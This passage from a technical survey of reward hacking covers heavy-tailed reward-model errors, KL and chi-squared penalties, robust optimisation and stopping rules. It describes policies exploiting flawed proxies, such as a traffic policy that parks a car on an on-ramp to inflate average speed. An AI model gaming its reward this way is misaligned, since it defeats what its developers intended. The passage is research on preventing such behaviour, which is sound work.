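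The true reward gains almost nothing if it is light-tailed. For a normally distributed reward, the gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which is only 0.017σ in the last row. This limit also appears in the scaling law of Aouad and colleagues, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of the same form for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for a huge learned reward with no improvement in true reward over the reference policy. The forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier account of the same theorems, notes that the outcome can be even worse if the true reward is itself heavy-tailed, because nothing then prevents it from falling without limit.

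### Light tails and independence

There is also a positive theorem. If the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the best penalised policy grows without limit as $\lambda$ falls.

The exponential formula explains this result. The weight on an output is $e^{\hat r/\lambda}=e^{r/\lambda}\,e^{\varepsilon/\lambda}$. Under independence, the error factor has the same average at every level of true reward, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. The policy earns exactly the true reward it would have earned with a perfect reward model, and the error only wastes divergence. If both parts are standard normal and $\lambda=0.5$, the true reward is 2 with or without the error, but the KL divergence is 4 nats with it and 2 without. (This requires a finite normalising constant, which an exponential tail allows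 only for large enough $\lambda$.)

The error's tails matter in the same way if one keeps only outputs whose learned reward exceeds a threshold. Suppose the true reward is standard normal and the independent error has tail probability $1/t^2$. Outputs that pass a threshold of 10 have an average true reward of about 0.2, and those that pass a threshold of 100 average about 0.02, because nearly all of them pass due to a large error. Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of this result and of its light-tailed counterpart.

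Only the positive theorem assumes that the error is independent of the true reward, and this is doubtful in practice. For example, a reward model that overrates length makes its largest errors on padded answers, which are also worse. Because reward models appear to have light tails, Kwa and colleagues think such dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall.

Weaker assumptions that sound sufficient are not. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 if the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. It is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. Yet a very high learned reward almost always comes from a mediocre output with a lucky error, so the average true reward cannot grow past 1. (They give the limit as 0, but selection still favours the better outputs within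 that range, which makes it 1.)

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. If the true reward and the error are jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, the average true reward of outputs whose learned reward exceeds a high threshold $m$ is about

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

This grows with $m$ whenever the true reward varies more than the error. It can fall if the error varies more. For example, with $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$, the true reward drops by 0.25 for each unit of $m$. But $a+c$ is also the covariance between the learned and true rewards, so such a reward model would be negatively correlated with the true reward even on ordinary data, and a routine test would reveal this. The rise and fall seen in language models requires a more complicated dependence between the true reward and the error.

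Their second case combines dependence with a heavy tail. The true reward is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, and large errors are most likely where it is small. When the error has a tail probability of $1/t^2$, outputs with a learned reward above 10 have an average true reward of about 0.01, close to the minimum of zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation does harm, whereas in the weak form it is only useless. A lighter error tail makes the average true reward fall faster in this case, so the weight of the tail alone does not determine the damage.

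### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model.

The Pythia model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on the Llama texts were approximately normal. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Llama texts are the more relevant test, since no developer would use a reference policy that writes random tokens.

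Random sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for ordinary Llama text, but its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time and otherwise behaved normally would gain

$$0.01\times(2.24+0.33)\approx0.026$$

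in learned reward, at a cost of $0.01\times(1340+\log 0.01)\approx13.35$ nats. For the same divergence, the policy could instead return only the top one in 630,000 of its ordinary responses. With $\lambda=0.1$, the adversarial text would have to score about 134 above average to be worth producing at all.

This is good evidence that the construction in the theorem would not have worked with the text the search found, but weaker evidence about Starling in general. The search maximised reward without regard to probability, and the resulting text was about as improbable as random tokens, at roughly 10 nats per token. A fluent response that Starling overrated could have been far more probable. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. The experiment also measured the learned reward, not its error. Light tails in the learned reward suggest light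 tails in the error, but a heavy-tailed error could in principle cancel against a heavy-tailed true reward.

Later work has not overturned the finding. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, and they had to add heavy tails artificially for one experiment.

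Heavy tails are more plausible when the reward comes from something other than a reward model. The forum post gives the examples of financial returns, bugs in physics simulators that produce values thousands of times larger than normal, and judges that rate on an unlimited scale and can be manipulated into writing an enormous number.

### Whether training would find such a policy

The theorem shows that bad policies exist, not that training leads to them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the learned reward and the divergence would both keep growing, in which case the true reward could grow too. They worry more about developers holding the divergence at a fixed target. A policy can then use its limited divergence to give better answers or to exploit a few extreme reward errors, and the errors raise the learned reward more. They base this argument on a toy model, without an experiment.

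Sampling is another obstacle, because an algorithm that learns from sampled outputs has little opportunity to reinforce very rare ones. In the second row of the table, the reference policy exceeds the threshold once in 100 million outputs, so a run that draws 10 million outputs from it has about a 10% chance of including even one that does. In the third row, that chance is one in 100,000.

A commenter on the forum post added that any output extreme enough to change the policy should be easy to catch as an outlier during training. In response, the post was revised to claim only that it could be difficult, rather than impossible, to distinguish such a policy from the reference by watching its actions. The remaining concern was that future training methods might generalise to high-reward behaviour that never occurred in training or produce rewards that people cannot inspect.

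### Bounded rewards

Limiting each output's reward rules out the construction. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.01 can raise its expected reward by at most $\sqrt{0.01/2}$, or about 0.07. Kwa and colleagues note that limiting only the average reward makes the problem worse, because a policy near that limit can then improve its objective only by reducing the divergence, and a few extreme outputs let it do so.

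*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the learned reward with $\sigma(\hat r-\hat r_{\text{ref}})$, where $\hat r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a response from the reference policy. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the reward model's probability that a person would prefer the new response to the reference response. The probability is already 0.95 when the new response scores 3 points higher, so an extreme error adds almost no more reward than a moderate one.

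They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for one pass through the data and had another language model compare it with the starting model. The trained model's length-corrected win rate was 70.8% with the bounded reward and 0.1% with the original one. A bound alone was not enough, since clipping the reward to within one standard deviation of its running average gave a win rate of 0%.

The improvement is also weak evidence about heavy tails. Fu and colleagues attribute much of it to the critic, a network that predicts future reward during training and learns poorly when rewards are large. The improvement was smaller with an algorithm that has no critic.

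Bounding a reward can also discard important information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program, which would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one if both received the minimum reward.

### Other limits on the policy

The forum post suggests limiting how many times more likely an action can be under the policy than under the reference policy. If the data come from the reference policy, this directly limits the coverage ratio. With a ratio of at most 100, a policy can do no better than return only the top 1% of the reference policy's outputs. Their average reward is 20 with the $1/t^2$ tail, however strong the optimisation. Best-of-n already limits the ratio to $n$.

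Zhang and colleagues study a family of measures that includes both extremes, the Rényi divergences:

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this quantity becomes the KL divergence, and as $\alpha$ grows, it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio. At $\alpha=2$, which corresponds to a limit on the chi-squared divergence, all three policies in the table have a value of about 4.6, so moving the threshold further out no longer reduces it.

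They prove that a limit on $D_\alpha$, for any $\alpha$ above 1, keeps the learned reward finite if its tail falls at least as fast as $\exp(-t^\theta)$ for some positive $\theta$, up to scale. This condition covers many heavy tails but not power laws. For a tail of $1/t^2$, $\alpha$ must be greater than 2. The theorem bounds only the learned reward, so it rules out runaway errors but doesn't guarantee any gain in true reward.

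*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses the term "heavy tail" for a different problem. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a heavy tail means that many responses score near the maximum. When the tail is heavy, the method selects responses more cautiously. All rewards bounded in this way are light-tailed by the definition of Kwa and colleagues.

Other alternatives change what the penalty measures. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises unusual outputs in the reward model's internal features instead of comparing token probabilities, so that the policy is less constrained. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues drop the reference policy and penalise the squared size of the gradient of the expected reward. This favours flat maxima, where small changes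 to the policy reduce the reward only slightly. They argue that exploitable errors tend to be sharp peaks.

In one of their tests, a small language model was trained on school maths using a judge that scored each answer from 1 to 5. Without any penalty, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. It reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty. Accuracy collapsed even though the reward could never exceed 5, so bounding the reward does not prevent ordinary reward hacking. The KL penalty helped here, but it reduced accuracy in a test with a smaller model and a rule-based reward. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour a maximum that is flat but wrong.

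### Pessimism without knowing the data distribution

None of these methods requires the labelled responses to resemble the reference policy's, but none corrects for the mismatch either. The guarantees for earlier pessimistic versions of DPO assume that the developer knows the distribution of the labelled responses, which is often false. For example, UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public.

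In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) use disagreement between policies instead. They split the comparisons into separate subsets and train a policy on each with a cautious version of the DPO loss, which infers a slightly smaller reward gap from each comparison. The final policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any of these policies assigns, after correcting for each policy's arbitrary constant.

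Suppose one member gives responses A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.95 and 0.05. Ignoring the correction, the minimums are 0.6 and 0.05, which normalise to give a final policy that produces B about 8% of the time. Averaging the members' probabilities would have given 22.5%. To sample from the combined policy, one can draw a response from either member and accept it with probability equal to the minimum for that response divided by the probability that member gives it. This takes more draws the more the members disagree, so the larger experiments approximate it by applying the minimum to each token.

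Barla and colleagues prove that this method has the usual advantage of pessimism, which is that its guarantee requires good coverage of only the best policy. But the proof applies only to a finite table of prompts and responses, and the bound grows with the number of prompts and the square of the number of responses, so it is far too large to guarantee anything for a language model.

The experiments are more informative. On UltraFeedback, ordinary DPO's win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped, while the combined policy's levelled off. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the combined policy at its best beat the starting model 76.1% of the time, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two earlier pessimistic methods. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%.

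The method still includes a KL penalty towards the reference policy. The members also all start from the same pretrained model, so they can share mistakes that taking the minimum will not remove, just as the reward models in an ensemble can.

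## Traffic control and limits on the states a policy visits

In a task with many steps, each action affects which states come next, so a policy can stay close to the reference policy in every decision and still reach very different states. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore propose limiting the states a policy visits as well as its actions.

One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a policy controls some of the cars near a highway on-ramp and a model of human driving controls the rest. The true reward is higher when commutes are shorter. The proxy reward, written by hand, is the average speed of all the cars. In ordinary traffic, average speed is higher when commutes are shorter. But the optimised policy stops a car on the ramp indefinitely. Cars on the highway no longer have to let others merge, so the average speed rises, while the drivers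 behind the stopped car never finish their commutes. Human drivers rarely do this, so the flaw in the proxy would not show up in ordinary traffic data.

### How small changes in action add up

In another of their simulations, a policy gives insulin to a patient with diabetes. If it gives slightly less than the reference policy each time, every decision looks normal on its own, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

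A simplified version of an example from their proofs shows the size of the effect. Suppose a policy starts almost every run in a good state and has a 1% chance at each step of leaving it permanently. With a discount factor of 0.99, it spends half of its discounted time in the good state. If the chance of leaving doubles to 2%, that share falls to a third. The KL divergence between the two policies' choices in the good state is only 0.004 nats. With a discount factor of 0.999 and chances of 0.1% and 0.2%, the shares are still a half and a third, but the divergence drops to 0.0004 nats.

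Laidlaw and colleagues use this construction to prove that no penalty on the average divergence between action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward. The result holds for KL divergence and many other measures, under any scaling. They fix the penalty first and then choose a task long enough to make it fail, so a designer could avoid this particular construction by raising the penalty weight in proportion to the length of the task.

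For a language model that answers one prompt, limiting actions is equivalent to limiting visited states. With KL divergence, this remains true if each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each state. The difference matters once a model uses tools or holds a conversation, because the next state then also depends on something outside the model.

### Correlation under the reference policy

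Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation $\rho$ with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

This definition excludes rewards that were never reasonable, such as the negative of the true reward. It also makes the reference policy's performance the threshold for failure, which is natural because the designer could have used that policy instead of the trained one. The definition allows the two rewards to differ by any amount in states the reference policy never visits.

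Learned rewards also fit the definition. If a learned reward's mean squared error under the reference policy is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least $1-\varepsilon$. A small absolute error does not guarantee a high correlation. In the original one-in-a-thousand example, the absolute error was small, but the correlation was −1 because the bad output was the only one whose reward differed from zero and the learned reward had the wrong sign there.

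### A lower bound on the true gain

Let $G$ be the average true reward of a policy $\pi$ minus that of the reference policy, in units of the true reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. Let $\hat G$ be the same quantity for the proxy. If $\pi$ visits only states and actions that the reference policy also visits, then

$$G\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\Big(\hat G-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}\!\left[\frac{d_\pi}{d_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right]-1.$$

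The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is based on the ratio of a situation's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. It equals the average of this ratio over the situations the policy visits, minus one. When the reference policy supplies the data, $\chi^2$ is therefore at most the coverage ratio minus one.

For the proof, rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and call them $z$ (true) and $\hat z$ (proxy). The difference $e=\hat z-\rho z$ then has mean 0 and variance $1+\rho^2-2\rho^2=1-\rho^2$. Its average under the new policy is

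$$\hat G-\rho G=\sum_{s,a}\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,e\cdot\frac{d_\pi-d_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{ref}}}}\;\le\;\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2},$$

where the last step is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Rearranging gives the theorem.

Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and the proxy gain is 1.5 standard deviations. With $\chi^2=4$, the true gain is at least (1.5 − 0.87)/0.9, or 0.70. With $\chi^2=25$, the lower bound is −0.75, so the theorem does not rule out reward hacking. The lower bound becomes negative once $\chi^2$ passes about 11.8.

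A high correlation protects little against a large shift. Suppose ordinary outputs have a reward of +1 or −1, equally often, and the proxy scores them all correctly. One bad output, with probability 0.001, has a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of +2. The correlation is 0.996, but the policy that maximises the proxy always gives the bad output. Its $\chi^2$ is 999 and its proxy gain is about 2, so the theorem's upper bound on the loss is 1.00 standard deviation, which equals the actual loss.

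The same inequality limits a policy's proxy gain to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The guarantee is therefore positive only if the proxy gain exceeds a fraction $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ of that limit. This fraction is 14% at a correlation of 0.99, 44% at 0.9 and 87% at 0.5. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any correlation below 1 there are tasks in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive guarantee. In such a task, maximising the bound keeps the policy from getting worse than the reference but may not make it better.

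### Experiments in five environments

The theorem suggests maximising the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda=\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. Nobody can calculate $\chi^2$ exactly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator network to tell the trained policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. When trained perfectly, the discriminator outputs the logarithm of $d_\pi/d_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Their algorithm, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy, and deducts more reward where the ratio is high.

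They tested it in these environments:

| Environment | True reward | What is wrong with the proxy | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes | Rewards average speed | Imitation of a standard model of human driving |
| Pandemic | Includes the political cost of restrictions | Omits that cost | Imitation of real and hand-written strategies |
| Glucose | Patient's health | Puts the cost of insulin first | Imitation of a standard insulin controller |
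| Language model | Score from an 8-billion-parameter reward model | Comes from a 70-million-parameter reward model | Fine-tuned 1.4-billion-parameter model |
| Tomato garden | Number of watered plants | Also rewards standing in a sprinkler, from where every plant looks watered | Policy trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions |

In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy. The next table gives each method's median true reward over five random seeds, using its best penalty weight. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

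| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomato garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Limit on actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Limit on actions, χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Limit on states, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
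| Limit on states, χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| Limit on states and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Limit on states and actions, χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward, no limit | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Every kind of limit prevented a collapse. But in the pandemic and glucose simulations, limits on actions left the policy performing about as well as it did at the start, while limits on visited states improved it. The glucose result fits the argument that small changes add up. In traffic, limiting visited states had only a small advantage, and limiting states alone was no better than limiting actions.

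For the language model, chi-squared was slightly better than KL and more reliable. GPT-4o-mini judged the win rate against the reference policy, which was between 52% and 54% for all five seeds with chi-squared. With KL, one of the five runs still ended in reward hacking, with a win rate of 12%. Chi-squared penalises outputs that were very rare under the reference policy much more heavily, because it grows with the probability ratio, while KL grows only with the ratio's logarithm.

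The comparison is limited because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to pick the best weights, and a developer would not have it. In traffic, dividing the best chi-squared weight on states and actions by four reduced the true reward from −1.15 to −54.35. The best such weight in the traffic, glucose and tomato tests was a fifth of $\sigma$, which is the value the theorem gives for a correlation of 0.98. In the tomato garden, the limited policy outperformed one trained on the true reward, probably because the reference policy was a good policy with noise added, so the penalty supplied information about the true reward.

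### Preparing for every reward with the same correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. The worst case has an exact formula:

$$G\;\ge\;\rho\,\hat G-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\hat G^2}.$$

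Splitting the true reward into a part proportional to the proxy and a remainder uncorrelated with it shows why. The first part contributes $\rho\hat G$. The remainder has standard deviation $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ and lowers the true reward most when it penalises exactly the policy changes that the proxy gain does not account for.

With a correlation of 0.9, a proxy gain of 1.5 and $\chi^2=4$, the new bound guarantees a true gain of 0.77 instead of 0.70. But both bounds reach zero at the same divergence, so the new one doesn't guarantee an improvement for any additional policies, though it does provide a more accurate target for training.

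The next table compares the new method with ORPO. Each pair gives the true reward, then the worst-case reward. A reward of zero equals the reference policy's average.

| Environment | ORPO | ORPO with a better-trained discriminator | Robust method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.91 / −19,600 | 10.26 / −13,500 | 12.70 / −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.04 / −5.3 million | 1.18 / −4.5 million | 1.25 / −63 |
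| Glucose | 6,000 / −27.5 | 6,300 / −8.8 | 6,300 / −1.7 |
| Language model | 8.30 / −1.84 | – | 5.38 / −0.10 |
| Tomato garden | 6.28 / −1.51 | 4.00 / −1.09 | 4.56 / −1.37 |

The robust method has a better worst case than ORPO in every test, but a lower true reward in traffic, the tomato garden and the language model test. Every worst-case figure is below zero, so none of these policies is guaranteed to beat the reference, though nearly all of them did. The worst-case figures exclude states that the reference policy never visits, where the worst case has no limit. In traffic, ORPO spent 0.04% of its time in such states and the robust method spent none. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to ORPO's discriminator being trained too little to estimate the ratio accurately.

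A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which excludes many implausible rewards. When only the proxy's features are used, the worst case rises above zero, to 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic simulation. When the true reward's features are used, including one that the proxy lacks, the worst case falls to −0.12 and −0.17. Like inverse reward design, the method depends on a list of every feature that might matter.

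Someone also has to choose which correlation to assume. In traffic, Liu and colleagues trained policies for assumed correlations of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, then calculated each policy's worst-case performance at several correlations. The policy trained for 0.3 did best even at 0.9, where it scored −22 and the policy trained for 0.9 scored −9,330. In theory, the policy trained for 0.9 should have done best there, so its training must have fallen well short of the optimum. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value when the correlation is unknown.

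### Why an unrestricted proxy is unsafe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) prove in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that a designer can almost never avoid the need for limits by finding a proxy that is imperfect but harmless. They call two rewards hackable if some policy scores higher than another under one reward but lower under the other. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies the same way, and a reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same value.

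The theorem concerns sets of policies that contain an open set, meaning that the set includes at least one policy whose action probabilities can all change slightly, in any direction, without taking it outside the set. On such a set, any pair of non-trivial, non-equivalent rewards is hackable.

A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and action, with the rewards as weights. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of visit frequencies, the one in which value increases fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small step increases value under one and decreases it under the other. An open set of policies contains both ends of such a step, so it contains two policies that the reward functions rank in opposite order.

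Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is safe if the robot either always cleans a room or never does, because any gain on the proxy means at least one more rewarded room is cleaned, which is worth at least as much to the owner as the kitchen. The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can also choose at random. Cleaning only the attic half the time then scores 0.5 on the proxy, while cleaning the kitchen always and the attic 40% of the time scores 0.4. The owner values these at 0.5 and 1.4.

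The impossibility theorem still holds when only policies close to optimal for the proxy are considered, since these also contain an open set. It also holds for nearly deterministic policies. But for a finite set of policies, a non-trivial and non-equivalent safe proxy exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates both results and adds a condition missing from the finite-set result, that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. It also proves a counterpart of the impossibility theorem for learned models of how an environment behaves, where even a finite set of policies does not ensure that a safe imperfect model exists.

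Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting either the set of policies or the optimisation. They concede that their definition may be too strict, because it counts even pairs of policies that would never arise in training. For example, one policy in a pair might have a dishwashing robot solve climate change by chance and get a low proxy reward for it.

The theorem still applies to the limit that Laidlaw and colleagues propose. If the reference policy gives every action a nonzero probability, the policies within a given chi-squared divergence of it still contain an open set, so the proxy ranks some of them wrongly. Their bound gives the weaker guarantee that a policy with a large enough proxy gain will not be worse than the reference.

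### Where optimisation changes direction

The theorem establishes that a misranked pair exists, but not when training will reach it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same geometry to explain why true reward often rises before it falls. The visit frequencies of all policies form a many-sided solid whose corners are deterministic policies. Training moves roughly in the direction that increases the proxy fastest. If the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, the true reward rises too. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and follow that face, which may lower the true reward.

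Suppose a robot cleans a kitchen with probability $x$ and an attic with probability $y$, both initially 0.5. The proxy reward is $2x+y$, but the owner would rather keep the robot out of the attic, so the true reward is $x-0.5y$. Training raises $x$ twice as fast as $y$ until $x=1$ and $y=0.75$, which increases the true reward from 0.25 to 0.625. After that, only $y$ can increase, and the true reward falls to 0.5 as $y$ reaches 1.

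Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping at the turn. Let $\theta$ be the largest angle that might separate the proxy from the true reward, and let $\varphi$ be the angle between the proxy and the direction in which the policy is moving. The true reward could be falling if $\theta+\varphi$ exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as $\cos\varphi<\sin\theta$. Since the proxy gain per unit of distance is proportional to $\cos\varphi$, the rule is to stop when

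$$\frac{\hat J(\pi_{i+1})-\hat J(\pi_i)}{\|d_{\pi_{i+1}}-d_{\pi_i}\|}\;<\;\sin\theta\,\|\hat r\|.$$

Here $\hat J$ is the average proxy reward, and $\|\hat r\|$ is the length of the proxy reward vector after removing any part that no policy can influence. In the example, the rewards are 53 degrees apart, so the threshold is 0.8 × 2.24, or 1.79. The average proxy reward rises by 2.24 per unit of distance before the turn and by 1 after it, so training stops at the turn.

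Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small grids, trees and random environments, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases without the rule, and in none with it. But stopping early lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of environment, because the rule has to be safe for every true reward within the angle, including ones that would have kept rising. If the robot's owner had wanted the attic clean, with a true reward of $x+2y$, stopping at the turn would have given up a third of the possible gain.

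They also derive the policy that does best under the worst true reward within the angle. Its objective rewards movement along the proxy and penalises movement at right angles to it, with weight $\tan\theta$. Liu and colleagues' robust objective has the same form, with the correlation in place of $\cos\theta$, but it measures movement from the reference policy and weights each situation by how often the reference policy visits it.

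This difference in weighting matters for learned rewards because labelled data from the reference policy can provide an estimate of the correlation, but fitting those data accurately does not put an upper limit on the angle. The angle also depends on rewards in situations that the data do not cover. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the amount of training data or from an expensive measure of the true reward, such as expert judgement. If the estimate is too small, the guarantee no longer holds.

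### The price of staying close

Like the KL penalty, these limits also block good policies far from the reference. If the reference policy takes an excellent action once in a thousand tries, a policy that always takes it has a chi-squared divergence of 999. At a correlation of 0.9, the theorem then guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain exceeds 13.8 standard deviations. If the reference policy never takes the action, no proxy gain is large enough to guarantee an improvement.

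In experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, the best limited policy closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and one trained on the true reward in the traffic and glucose simulations, but only 21% in the pandemic simulation. The bound can ensure near-optimal results if the reference policy is already near-optimal, but then there is little left to gain. Limiting the policy sacrifices the most performance when the reference policy imitates people and the aim is to do better than people, which is one of the main arguments for learning a reward.

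Karwowski and colleagues suggest that a designer could use the stopping rule to tell when the remaining uncertainty about the true reward starts to matter, collect more information about it, and then continue training.

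## Choosing which outputs people label before training

Getting more information about the true reward is expensive when a physician has to review a clinical note or a lawyer has to check a brief. A developer who can afford only a few expert labels has to choose which outputs to have labelled. Dandapanthula and colleagues study this choice for a model trained against an automated judge, usually another language model that scores outputs using a written rubric. The developer uses the experts' labels to correct the judge before training the model.

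Developers often label a sample of the current model's outputs. If the judge's worst errors are on outputs this model rarely produces, the sample will probably miss those outputs. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore treat the learning distribution $D$, from which the labelled outputs come, as a design choice.

### The envelope distribution

Let $j$ be the original judge, $\hat r$ the corrected one and $r$ the true reward. For any reward $f$, let $\pi_f$ be the best penalised policy, which is the reference policy reweighted by $\exp(f/\lambda)$. The regret bound of Dandapanthula and colleagues for the penalised problem is then

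$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\frac{1}{2\lambda}\Big(\max_{0\le t\le1}\,\max_y\frac{\pi_{f_t}(y)}{D(y)}\Big)\,\mathrm{Var}_D(r-\hat r),\qquad f_t=(1-t)\,\hat r+t\,r.$$

The proof starts from the fact that this regret equals $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\hat r}\,\|\,\pi_r)$. Moving gradually from $\hat r$ to $r$ turns the divergence into an integral:

$$\text{regret}=\frac1\lambda\int_0^1(1-t)\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{f_t}}(r-\hat r)\,dt.$$

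A change of measure then replaces each variance with the variance under $D$ times the coverage factor, and $\int_0^1 (1-t)\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}$.

More labels reduce the variance. The coverage factor depends on the choice of $D$, but also on the true reward, which nobody knows, and on the corrected judge, which does not exist until the labels arrive. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore take a set $F$ of plausible rewards and ask how likely each output could become under a policy trained on any of them:

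$$\bar\pi(y)=\max_{f\in F}\pi_f(y),\qquad D^\star(y)=\frac{\bar\pi(y)}{\sum_{y'}\bar\pi(y')}.$$

They call $D^\star$ the envelope distribution. It has the smallest worst-case coverage factor of any distribution, as Shtarkov proved in 1987 for data compression. For a given $D$, the worst case is the largest value of $\bar\pi(y)/D(y)$. This cannot be smaller than the average of the ratio under $D$, which is at least $\sum\bar\pi$ whenever the worst case is finite. Under the envelope distribution, the ratio is the same everywhere, so the worst case is $\sum\bar\pi$.

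For $F$, they use all rewards that differ from the judge's by a limited amount. The difference can have a variance of at most $M^2$ under $\pi_j$, the model trained against the uncorrected judge, and a range of at most $S$. Write $p$ for the probability that $\pi_j$ gives to an output. The envelope then has a simple formula:

$$\bar\pi(y)=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,e^{-\sigma/\lambda}},\qquad\sigma=\min\Big\{\frac{M}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},\,S\Big\}.$$

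Compared with $\pi_j$, the envelope shifts probability towards outputs that $\pi_j$ rarely gives.

Both ways to sample from the envelope begin by training $\pi_j$. Rejection sampling draws an output from $\pi_j$ and keeps it with probability $e^{-S/\lambda}\,\bar\pi(y)/p$. This needs no further training but may discard nearly every draw. The alternative is to train again with a bonus of $\lambda\log(\bar\pi(y)/p)$ added to the judge's reward, because the best penalised policy for the sum is exactly the envelope. In small problems where Dandapanthula and colleagues could compute the envelope, one optimiser recovered it in all 1,458 runs. Adam, the usual optimiser for neural networks, came close in only 81 of 486 runs when it used sampled gradients and the weakest penalty. They have not yet shown that the bonus works for a full language model.

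### One hundred rare errors

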